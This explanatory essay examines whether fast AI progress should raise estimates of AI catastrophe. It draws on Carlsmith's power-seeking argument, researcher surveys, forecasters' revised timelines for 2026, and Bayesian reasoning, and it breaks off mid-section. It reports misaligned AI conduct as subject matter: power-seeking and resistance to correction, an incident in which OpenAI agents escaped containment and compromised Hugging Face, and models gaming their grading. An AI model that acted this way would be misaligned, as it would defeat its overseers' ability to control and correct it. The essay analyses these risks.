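# How researchers' views on AI capabilities shift, and whether fast progress makes AI safety arguments more credible

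## Capability forecasts, safety arguments and how evidence changes belief

AI capabilities are what AI systems can do, from translating a sentence to proving a theorem. For about a decade they have grown faster than most researchers forecast. AI safety is the study of how these systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The worst harm it considers is people permanently losing control of the systems they have built. Views about capabilities and safety tend to shift together, so when a much better system appears, people who had dismissed the danger become worried. This shift may not be justified, because a more capable system is not necessarily more dangerous.

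In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, sceptical academics, himself included, said there would be plenty of warning before any AI takeover. They said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AIs solved major mathematics problems, perhaps even the Clay Millennium Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Aaronson now thinks that "the wild prophecies have come true" and has changed his view to match. He has little patience with people who respond to each new feat by naming a harder one and promising to reconsider when AI manages that.

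In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) describes a sharper change of mind. When he met young researchers who had devoted their careers to the danger of rogue AI, he thought they were wasting their talent. He began to doubt this as AI kept learning to do things that the sceptics he trusted had ruled out. When OpenAI then published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open mathematics problems, he went back to check what else those sceptics had predicted.

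Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had all expected less progress than occurred.

### Two questions

How capable AI will become and whether capable AI will be dangerous are separate questions, and not all of Aaronson's warning signs bear on both. An AI solving a Millennium Problem would be evidence of its capabilities, whereas an AI breaking out of containment would be evidence of both its capabilities and how it behaves when its operators want to contain it.

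A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. A timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will reach some named level, usually given as the year by which they think it 50% likely. Both address only how capable AI will become. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports a large change in his timeline. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 plausible. He cites AI's progress in fields where people can check the answers and the evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, both of which concern capability. A reader could accept all of this and still expect the resulting systems to do as their operators ask, while someone who thinks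 superintelligence is a century away could be sure that it would be lethal.

Concluding that capable AI would be dangerous requires a safety argument, which is an argument that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe unless people solve specific problems first. These arguments vary, and many mix the question of how capable AI will become with the question of how dangerous it would be, so it helps to have one that sets out its steps separately.

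### The six premises of Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made such an argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Its central idea is that power is useful for almost any purpose. If a system makes plans to reach an objective, and understands the world well enough to see how money, computing power or freedom from interference would help, it has a reason to acquire and keep them. This may do no harm if the objective is the one its designers intended, but if it isn't, the same reasoning gives the system grounds to resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread.

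The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is good enough to represent the consequences of gaining or losing power over people. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if treating it as one predicts what it will do, even if it has nothing like a human inner life. By that standard AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is a planner, unlike a thermostat. But AlphaGo lacks the third property because it models only the game of Go.

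Carlsmith then gives six premises about the period up to 2070 and assigns each a credence, which is how strongly he believes it, expressed as a probability. Each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, in plain words | Carlsmith's credence | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | Capability and timing |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | Mainly capability: whether anyone builds them |
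| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | Safety |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | Safety |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. | 40% | Safety |
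| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | Safety, and partly a judgement of value |

Premise 2 is the hardest to place in this division. It is an economic claim, and it would be false if narrow tools that don't make plans turned out to do most of the valuable work. It is closer to premise 1 than to the others because it affects whether the systems will exist at all. The placement of the other premises is less doubtful. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which reworks Carlsmith's argument into shorter claims, puts the arrival of the systems under "timelines" and has separate headings for misalignment (AI goals that conflict with human ones), power-seeking, disempowerment and existential catastrophe.

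Carlsmith also offers different kinds of support for different premises. For premise 1, he cites forecasts. One is a model by Ajeya Cotra that starts from estimates about the human brain, extrapolates trends in machine learning and puts the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%. Another comes from the public forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for the first artificial general intelligence was then 2038. He covers this in less than a page and invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own probability.

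Carlsmith bases his estimates for the safety premises on reasoning about how people train and use AI. Developers search for systems that score well on behaviour they can measure, and they neither directly control nor fully understand the objectives that result. This supports premise 3. However, Carlsmith thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might remove a good deal of it, and that ordinary testing would expose many faults before release, at least in systems that do not actively hide them. He therefore gives premise 3 a probability of 40%. He gives premise 4 a higher figure because it takes the difficulty in premise 3 as given. If flawed systems are tempting to deploy, some of the less careful developers will probably deploy them. The main reason to doubt premise 4 is that smaller accidents should come first and give people a chance to react. Premise 5 requires far more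 than a trillion dollars of damage, which is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, because it concerns the end of human control.

Multiplying the six credences gives Carlsmith's overall figure:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

This 5% is a risk estimate, a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. People in the field often call this kind of estimate p(doom). Carlsmith's covers only catastrophes of this one type before 2070, and he later raised it. He also asks readers not to treat the number as firm. Low values for every premise gave him about 1%, high values gave about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

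Carlsmith lists several problems with long chains of premises. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones. They are also reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the overall estimate. And a catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises is false. As a partial check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%. He gives this agreement little weight, though, and by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

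### Risk as a product of two factors

For the question of how progress should affect worry, most of this detail can go. What remains is a rough formula:

risk estimate ≈ P(people build advanced AI) × P(catastrophe, given that they build it)

P stands for "the probability that". Capability forecasts supply the left-hand factor and safety arguments supply the right-hand one. Carlsmith's figures fit the formula in two ways. If premise 1 alone represents the building of advanced AI, the factors are 65% and about 8%. If premises 1 and 2 together represent it, the factors are 52% and about 10%. The product is 5% in both cases.

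Suppose a reader starts from these figures and then becomes certain that people will build such systems well before 2070, as anyone who shares Patel's timeline more or less must be. The left-hand factor rises to 1, its maximum, and the risk estimate goes from 5% to 8% or 10%. A reader who starts with Carlsmith's numbers and ends at 50% must also have changed their mind about what happens once the systems exist.

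The formula is only rough because its right-hand factor, the chance of catastrophe, may depend on *when* advanced AI arrives. In explaining why he gives premise 3 no more than 40%, Carlsmith notes that fifty years is a long time to get better at controlling what AI systems aim at. If advanced AI arrives in four years, most of that time is lost. Faster progress can therefore raise the right-hand factor too, even without any new discovery about how AI behaves. People disagree about the size of this effect, which depends on whether safety research needs calendar time or mainly needs advanced systems to study.

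### Likelihood ratios

The formula describes a belief at one moment. For how a belief should change when evidence comes in, the standard account is Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. It is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 20% in a claim is the same as odds of 1 to 4, one part for the claim and four parts against. The rule is then a single multiplication:

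odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will match the best human researchers by 2030. An AI then solves a famous open problem in mathematics. This person thinks such a result had a 60% chance of happening by now if the forecast is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the odds that the forecast is true rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and the person's credence rises from 20% to about 43%.

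This calculation does not include how impressive the proof is. If the person had thought the result was 90% likely if the claim is true and 80% likely if it is false, the ratio would have been only slightly above 1, and the same proof would have moved them only from 20% to about 22%.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the claim, so the same evidence can strongly support one claim and have no bearing on another. Carlsmith's third premise is that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. If an AI was just as likely to solve the mathematics problem whether or not that premise is true, the ratio is 1 and credence in the premise should not change. An AI agent's escape from containment is more likely to be evidence about the premise, but how much it counts depends on how much more probable the escape was if the premise is true. Someone who thinks poorly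 secured systems would produce such escapes in any case will give a ratio close to 1.

### Direct and indirect effects of progress

A proof in mathematics is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but it could reasonably have made some people more afraid in two ways.

The direct effect of progress is the change in a risk estimate that occurs because advanced AI now looks more likely or nearer. This effect doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of other people. It changes the left-hand factor of the formula, and also the right-hand factor to the extent that an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare.

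The indirect effect is the change that comes from trusting people more because they forecast the progress. Some people who predicted that AI would advance very fast also said that it would be dangerous. When they turn out to be right about the speed, a listener may give more weight to their warnings. The size of this effect depends on how much being reliable about speed indicates being reliable about danger.

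Bregman's essay relies on the indirect effect almost from the start. He asks which of two imagined groups of experts the reader should listen to, one that says reasonable things but keeps being wrong, or one that says things he finds impossible to believe but keeps being right. The two effects are harder to separate in Aaronson's case. The events on his old list make powerful AI look closer, and they also fulfil what he calls prophecies, which reflects well on whoever made them.

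Researchers disagree about how large either effect should be, and most hold one of four views. Some hold that only surprising progress should change a risk estimate, because anyone who expected the progress had already allowed for it. Others think that people who foresaw fast progress when most did not have earned more trust on safety as well. A third group disagrees with both and holds that, whatever the speed of progress, safety arguments need their own evidence about how AI systems behave and whether people can control them. A fourth group denies that anyone can justify a precise probability of AI catastrophe, in which case there is no single number for progress to raise.

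## How researchers' forecasts and risk estimates moved from 2016 to 2026

The longest record of what AI researchers expect comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Since 2016 it has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences, with almost identical questions each time. Respondents estimate when very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to turn out disastrously. Over the first three surveys, the expected date came much closer, but the typical probability of disaster did not change.

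### The AI Impacts surveys

The date is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate when such machines could be built, not when businesses would adopt them, and assume that science continues without a major disruption. Each person gives three points, such as the years by which they think HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The survey team fits a curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points and averages the curves. The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. Individual curves differ enormously, so the headline date does not represent a typical respondent's view.

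The dates below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), and the risk figures come from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

| Wave | Respondents | Year by which HLMI is 50% likely | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

Researchers' aggregate forecast date hardly moved from 2016 to 2022. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, first gave it as 2059, and later data cleaning shifted it to 2060. Grace described the timeline as about eight years shorter because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were just the time that had passed since 2016.

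The next wave took place in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the year by which HLMI was forecast to be 50% likely moved 13 years earlier. Forecasts for narrower tasks changed far less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both waves, the 50% year moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The year by which HLMI was forecast to be 10% likely also moved only slightly, from 2029 to 2027.

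The 2047 date shouldn't be taken literally, because the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same achievement, the 50% year was 2116, almost seventy years later. That date had also moved earlier, from 2164 the year before, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than either year.

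Another 1,580 researchers answered the 2024 wave. AI Impacts summed up their views in the report's title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the expected dates moved earlier again.

AI Impacts measures respondents' risk estimates by asking them to suppose that HLMI exists and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for the worst outcome across 2,704 responses. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

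AI Impacts also asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of the question. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third.

### Why the median stayed at 5%

The survey question partly explains why researchers think advanced AI is no more likely to end in disaster, even though it now looks 13 years closer. Respondents assume that HLMI exists when they estimate its outcome, so their answers correspond to the right-hand factor in the formula for risk, the chance of catastrophe given that people build advanced AI. Greater confidence that someone will build it cannot raise that estimate.

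The extinction questions do not assume that HLMI exists, but two of the three versions have no deadline and the third allows a hundred years. Moving the HLMI forecast from 2060 to 2047 therefore makes little difference to the chance that it arrives in time. If a researcher's confidence that advanced AI will ever arrive rises from 90% to 95% and nothing else changes, a risk estimate of 5% rises to about 5.3%, which almost anyone would still report as 5%.

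The news could still have raised the median, because there was less time left to prepare or through the indirect effect of progress. Either effect may have been small, or it may have been larger than the median shows, because people answer in round numbers and the median then tends to stay the same when some answers change. For example, if 42 of 100 respondents answer below 5%, 20 answer exactly 5% and 38 answer above it, ten of those below 5% could move to 20% without changing the median.

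A mean would register that jump, but the mean seems to have fallen. Lecture slides about the 2023 survey, *Thousand Authors*, put the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome at 14% in the previous wave and 9% in 2023. Lecture slides are a weak source for the earlier figure, and a few very high answers can sway a mean. Even so, if rounding had hidden spreading alarm, the mean should have risen.

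Some critics also worry that people round up, writing 5% when they mean something like one in a million. AI Impacts replies that someone with an estimate that low who wanted to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to explain as tiny estimates rounded up. The reply is persuasive about the level of concern in any one year, but it doesn't explain why that level stayed the same.

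Changes in the sample could also have hidden a rise in worry. Different people answer each wave, and in 2023 AI Impacts expanded its invitations from authors at two publication venues to authors at six. If the newcomers were less worried, they could have offset growing worry among the rest. However, Grace and colleagues found that widening the pool had no notable effect on opinion.

The known biases in who responds also don't point clearly in one direction. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also took part less often, but they expected HLMI earlier and gave higher risk estimates. Such biases would have had to change by just the right amount between survey waves to keep the median risk estimate flat while timelines shortened.

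The remaining possibility is that researchers hold the two beliefs separately, so learning about the speed of AI does not prompt them to reconsider its danger. This fits well with a 2023 finding that respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. AI Impacts uses this finding to argue that committed worriers are not behind the result, and it does support that. It also suggests that many people give 5% as a way of saying disaster is unlikely but possible, more than as a calculated estimate, and so would not need to revise it when AI improves.

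The most likely explanation is that the questions mostly leave out the direct effect of earlier arrival, round numbers hide small changes, and many respondents have probably never considered how the arrival date affects the risk. But each survey wave has different respondents, so comparing medians cannot show whether the people who shortened their timelines also became more worried.

### The same people nine months apart

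The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the same AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also surveys members of the public for comparison. In spring 2026, it repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have affected human society by 2040. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

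Panellists answered using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by impact. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. Each panellist assigned probabilities to the levels, and the probability-weighted average level is that person's expected impact.

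Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average expected impact rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed (7.18 to 7.25). The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a technology of the century grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose a technology of the decade in 2025 and a technology of the century in 2026.

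These shifts are modest for nine months of rapid progress. About 74% of participants ended within one point of their original forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. One point on this scale separates credit cards from electricity, so some of the 74% may have changed their minds considerably. Still, large downward revisions were almost as common as large upward ones, although all the participants had lived through the same nine months.

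LEAP's repeated question measures how large people expect AI's impact to be, not whether they expect it to be good. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to wipe out humanity could both choose level 10. In the spring wave, the panel also asked whether AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive. About 70% of superforecasters thought so, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. The superforecasters, who had raised their estimates of AI's impact the most, were also the most hopeful about it, while the public had changed its estimates the least and was the least hopeful. A question about general benefit is a poor substitute for one about extinction, but this pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that people worry more about AI as they take it more seriously.

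The same wave included a question about artificial general intelligence, which the institute defined as affordable, commercially available AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Researchers in 2023 had already put HLMI at 2047, even though it is harder to achieve because it includes physical work. In May 2026, the median expert's forecast was still decades away from the forecasts that made headlines later that year.

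### Forecasters who changed their dates in 2026

The most closely documented revision came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI automates all coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had co-written the scenario, calculated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the advance to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. By July they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

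They then moved much further. The group's forecasts centre on a "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives roughly when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, thought it 50% likely before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

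The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was improving AI about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this the AI Futures Project calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is consistent with a multiplicative split (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's own model had given a speed-up that large by November a probability below 4%.

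The group also extended several recent trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, pointed to the second half of 2027. The share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated pointed to late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI increased their output pointed to mid-2028. The group then reran its full model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In half of those futures, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027.

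The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks. Several of them rely on what one company has reported about itself, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is 1.3, then by the same calculation AI accounts for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The authors published quickly, acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, and could not settle why their earlier model had failed, but they were confident in the overall conclusion. Their own model had given the result such a low probability that they certainly had reason to change it, but the result did not establish how far to move the date.

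Their view of the danger had not changed. They argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human aims, and that letting a misaligned one build its successors would be extremely bad. The new dates made that problem more urgent, and the authors called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Other forecasters also shortened their timelines that autumn. The news site Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Dwarkesh Patel announced his shorter timeline the same month.

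Ege Erdil was among those with later forecasts. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which is later than the AI Futures Project's forecast but earlier than those in the surveys, where researchers only three years before had expected the automation of all occupations after 2100.

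### Public warnings from July to November 2026

While forecasters were changing their dates, people inside AI companies spoke openly about catastrophe. On 28 July, employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the number later reached 1,386.

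The signatories acted mainly because they believed that companies might be close to automating AI research, and saw "a real risk" that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also pointed to competition, which discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not accuse the companies of recklessness. Not all of them expected the remedy to work, and one warned in a comment that a badly designed version could make matters worse.

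Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, objected to how AI companies were behaving. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In resignation posts included in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon accused both companies of failing to act responsibly. Coxon also claimed that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior staff were more guarded in the press than in private. According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon thought the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Even someone who accepted this description of the companies would need separate reasons to think their systems would be dangerous.

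Other warnings followed within days. In Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, a safety researcher still at Anthropic put the probability of this happening within ten years above 10%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and called this "ridiculously high". His estimate appeared in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, which focused on company conduct. Both figures are roughly in line with AI Impacts' 2023 findings, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But people at the leading companies were now giving such numbers to newspapers.

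In September, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In November, he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high, according to Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He was worried about alignment, because he thought that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If he is right, this is evidence for Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard safe systems are to build. Christiano's three-year timeframe also depends on how capable AI becomes in that time.

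The highest figure came from the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. According to the full title, the answers will not come until it is too late. This concern is closest to alignment, because it is about whether people can establish that a system is safe before they depend on it.

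The warnings also followed a real incident. OpenAI's agents had escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused some of its development work in response. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes this alongside an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin attributes the sudden alarm to both the incidents and the researchers' warnings. Faster progress alone therefore does not explain the autumn's statements.

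### Who speaks in public

People who make public statements about AI risk are not a random sample of researchers. The press covers researchers who resign out of fear, but not colleagues who keep working as usual. Similarly, an open letter lists the people who signed it, but not those who read it and declined. The bias may also run the other way. If Coxon is right that senior staff soften their views for the press, then public statements understate some of their fear.

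Self-selection can affect risk estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. Researchers who answered the original question in 2023 gave a mean estimate of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The paper suggests several causes for the gap, including small changes to the question, more than two years of AI progress, and the audience's choice to attend.

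Broader surveys of researchers have found much less alarm. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers "suggests not". AI Impacts notes that only 4% of the people contacted for what appears to be the same survey responded, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey. Even a large survey can miss a great deal when so few people respond. Both surveys also took place before the events of 2026, and ordinary researchers may have become more worried since then without resigning or signing anything.

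## The view that only surprising progress should change the estimated risk

People who grow more worried with each new AI model are often reacting to progress they already expected. Joe Carlsmith, who used a six-premise argument to estimate a 5% risk of catastrophe, thinks this is usually a mistake. In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he accepts that their growing worry can be reasonable if they did not expect AI to improve so much so soon, or if they also learned something else, such as that worried experts were quitting their jobs. But someone who expected a model such as GPT-4 learns little from its release, so if it frightens them, they should have been nearly as frightened beforehand.

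### Today's credence as an average of later ones

The argument rests on a rule of probability. Suppose a person will soon find out whether some event happens, such as the release of a very capable model. A catastrophe could follow whether or not the event happens, so its probability today is the sum of two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe, given the event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe, given no event)

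The right-hand side is an average of the two credences the person might hold after finding out, weighted by how likely each one is. Today's credence must equal that average, because if the average were higher, the person would already have a reason to be more worried.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). His example of breaking it comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, because it believed witches pretended to be virtuous. Under the rule, a good life can make guilt more probable only if a wicked life makes it less probable.

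Carlsmith applies the rule to a future model, for which he used the name GPT-6 several years before OpenAI released one. Suppose a person thinks it 80% likely that the model will be "scary smart", whatever that means to them. They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be:

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%

When the scary model arrives, the estimate rises by only eight points, to 50%. Rearranging the equation shows where the eight points come from:

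rise in the estimate = P(no event) × (risk given the event − risk given no event)

The first factor, 20%, measures how surprising the event was, and the second, 40 points, measures how much it matters to the risk. If the person had been 99% sure the model would arrive, its arrival would have raised their estimate by less than half a point. If they had given it only a 10% chance, their estimate would have risen from 14% to 50%. Surprise is therefore a matter of degree, and even an astonishing advance shouldn't change the estimate if the risk would have been the same without it.

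### Imagining the future too calmly

People often go wrong, Carlsmith thinks, when they imagine how they will react. The scary model is still far off, so the person in his example supposes that it would make them only 20% worried. They then calculate:

0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 10% = 18%

The arithmetic is correct, but when the model arrives, the person puts the risk at 50%. Their earlier estimate of 18% depended on a false prediction of how they would react to the model.

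Carlsmith uses a bet to show how this could lose someone money. The bet involves a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, setting aside the difficulty of collecting. The person agrees in advance to sell the ticket for $30 if the model turns out to be scary smart, which looks like a good deal because they expect to value it at $20 by then. When the time comes, they value it at $50 but still have to sell it for $30. By their own estimate they have lost $20, even though nobody deceived them.

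The bet shows that the two numbers are inconsistent, but not which one should change. If the later fear is justified, the person should have said 42% from the start. If it is an overreaction, 18% was right and they should calm down when the model arrives.

### How much a credence can be expected to grow

The averaging rule also limits how worried people can expect to become. Suppose someone puts the risk at 1% today but thinks there is a 20% chance that they will one day put it at 10%. That possibility alone contributes 20% × 10% = 2% to the average, double their current estimate. To be consistent, they can give at most a 10% chance to ever putting the risk that high.

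More generally, let *c* be today's credence and *p* the probability that it will grow to *x* times its present size. The futures in which it grows contribute at least *p* × *xc* to the average, and the other futures cannot contribute less than zero. The average must equal *c*, so:

*p* × *xc* ≤ *c*, which means *p* ≤ 1/*x*

A person should therefore never think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. The limit applies even if the credence reaches the higher level only briefly. Suppose they write down their credence when it first reaches *xc*, or at the end if it never does. The average of what they might write must still equal *c*, so the calculation is the same. For example, a researcher whose credence is 5%, the AI Impacts median, should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever reach Geoffrey Irving's 50%.

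This constraint is severe for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith gives the example of the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone with that estimate must be at least 99.99% sure that evidence will never raise it to 0.2%. The estimate would have to grow 50,000-fold to reach even 1%.

Suppose such a sceptic tries an impressive new model and starts to think the risk might be 1% after all. If the model's ability alone caused the change, they should previously have given a model that good less than a one-in-50,000 chance of appearing. Perhaps they did, but many sceptics doubt that AI is dangerous without doubting that it will improve. If the sceptic had thought such a model more likely than not, its arrival could at most have doubled their estimate, to 0.00004%. Thorstad later called one in five million "too generous". He also doubts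 that it makes sense to estimate AI risk at all, and Carlsmith suspects that this is the deeper disagreement.

The same reasoning applies to people who say they will worry once some condition is met. Carlsmith imagines someone who puts the risk below one in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for it. If they think such a paper is 10% likely within ten years, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above one in a thousand. Scott Aaronson remembers academics who said that the time to panic would be when AIs solved major mathematics problems. If they thought this was 20% likely in their lifetimes and would then have put the risk at 20%, their estimate should already have been at least 4%.

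The limit also applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe must think there is at most a 1% chance that their confidence will ever drop to 99%.

### When people can predict the direction of a change

Carlsmith points out that a rational person can sometimes predict whether their credence will rise or fall, because only the average of their possible future credences, weighted by probability, has to match their current one. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, should be 99% sure that their confidence will soon go up. They can't raise it now because the likely increase is one percentage point, while the unlikely decrease is 99 points. Similarly, the estimate in the GPT-6 example has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, so the expected change is zero.

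People should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already think is true. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* illustrates this with two rival statistical models that start at 50% each. On average, the data will move the first model's probability to 60% if that model is true and to 40% if the second is true. Someone who thinks the first model is more likely should therefore expect to grow more confident in it.

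People who think AI catastrophe is improbable should therefore normally expect to become less worried over time, for example because AI progress stalls or researchers learn to see inside AI systems and find nothing alarming. If they keep becoming more worried instead, something may be wrong with their estimate. Carlsmith uses an example from Katja Grace to explain an important exception.

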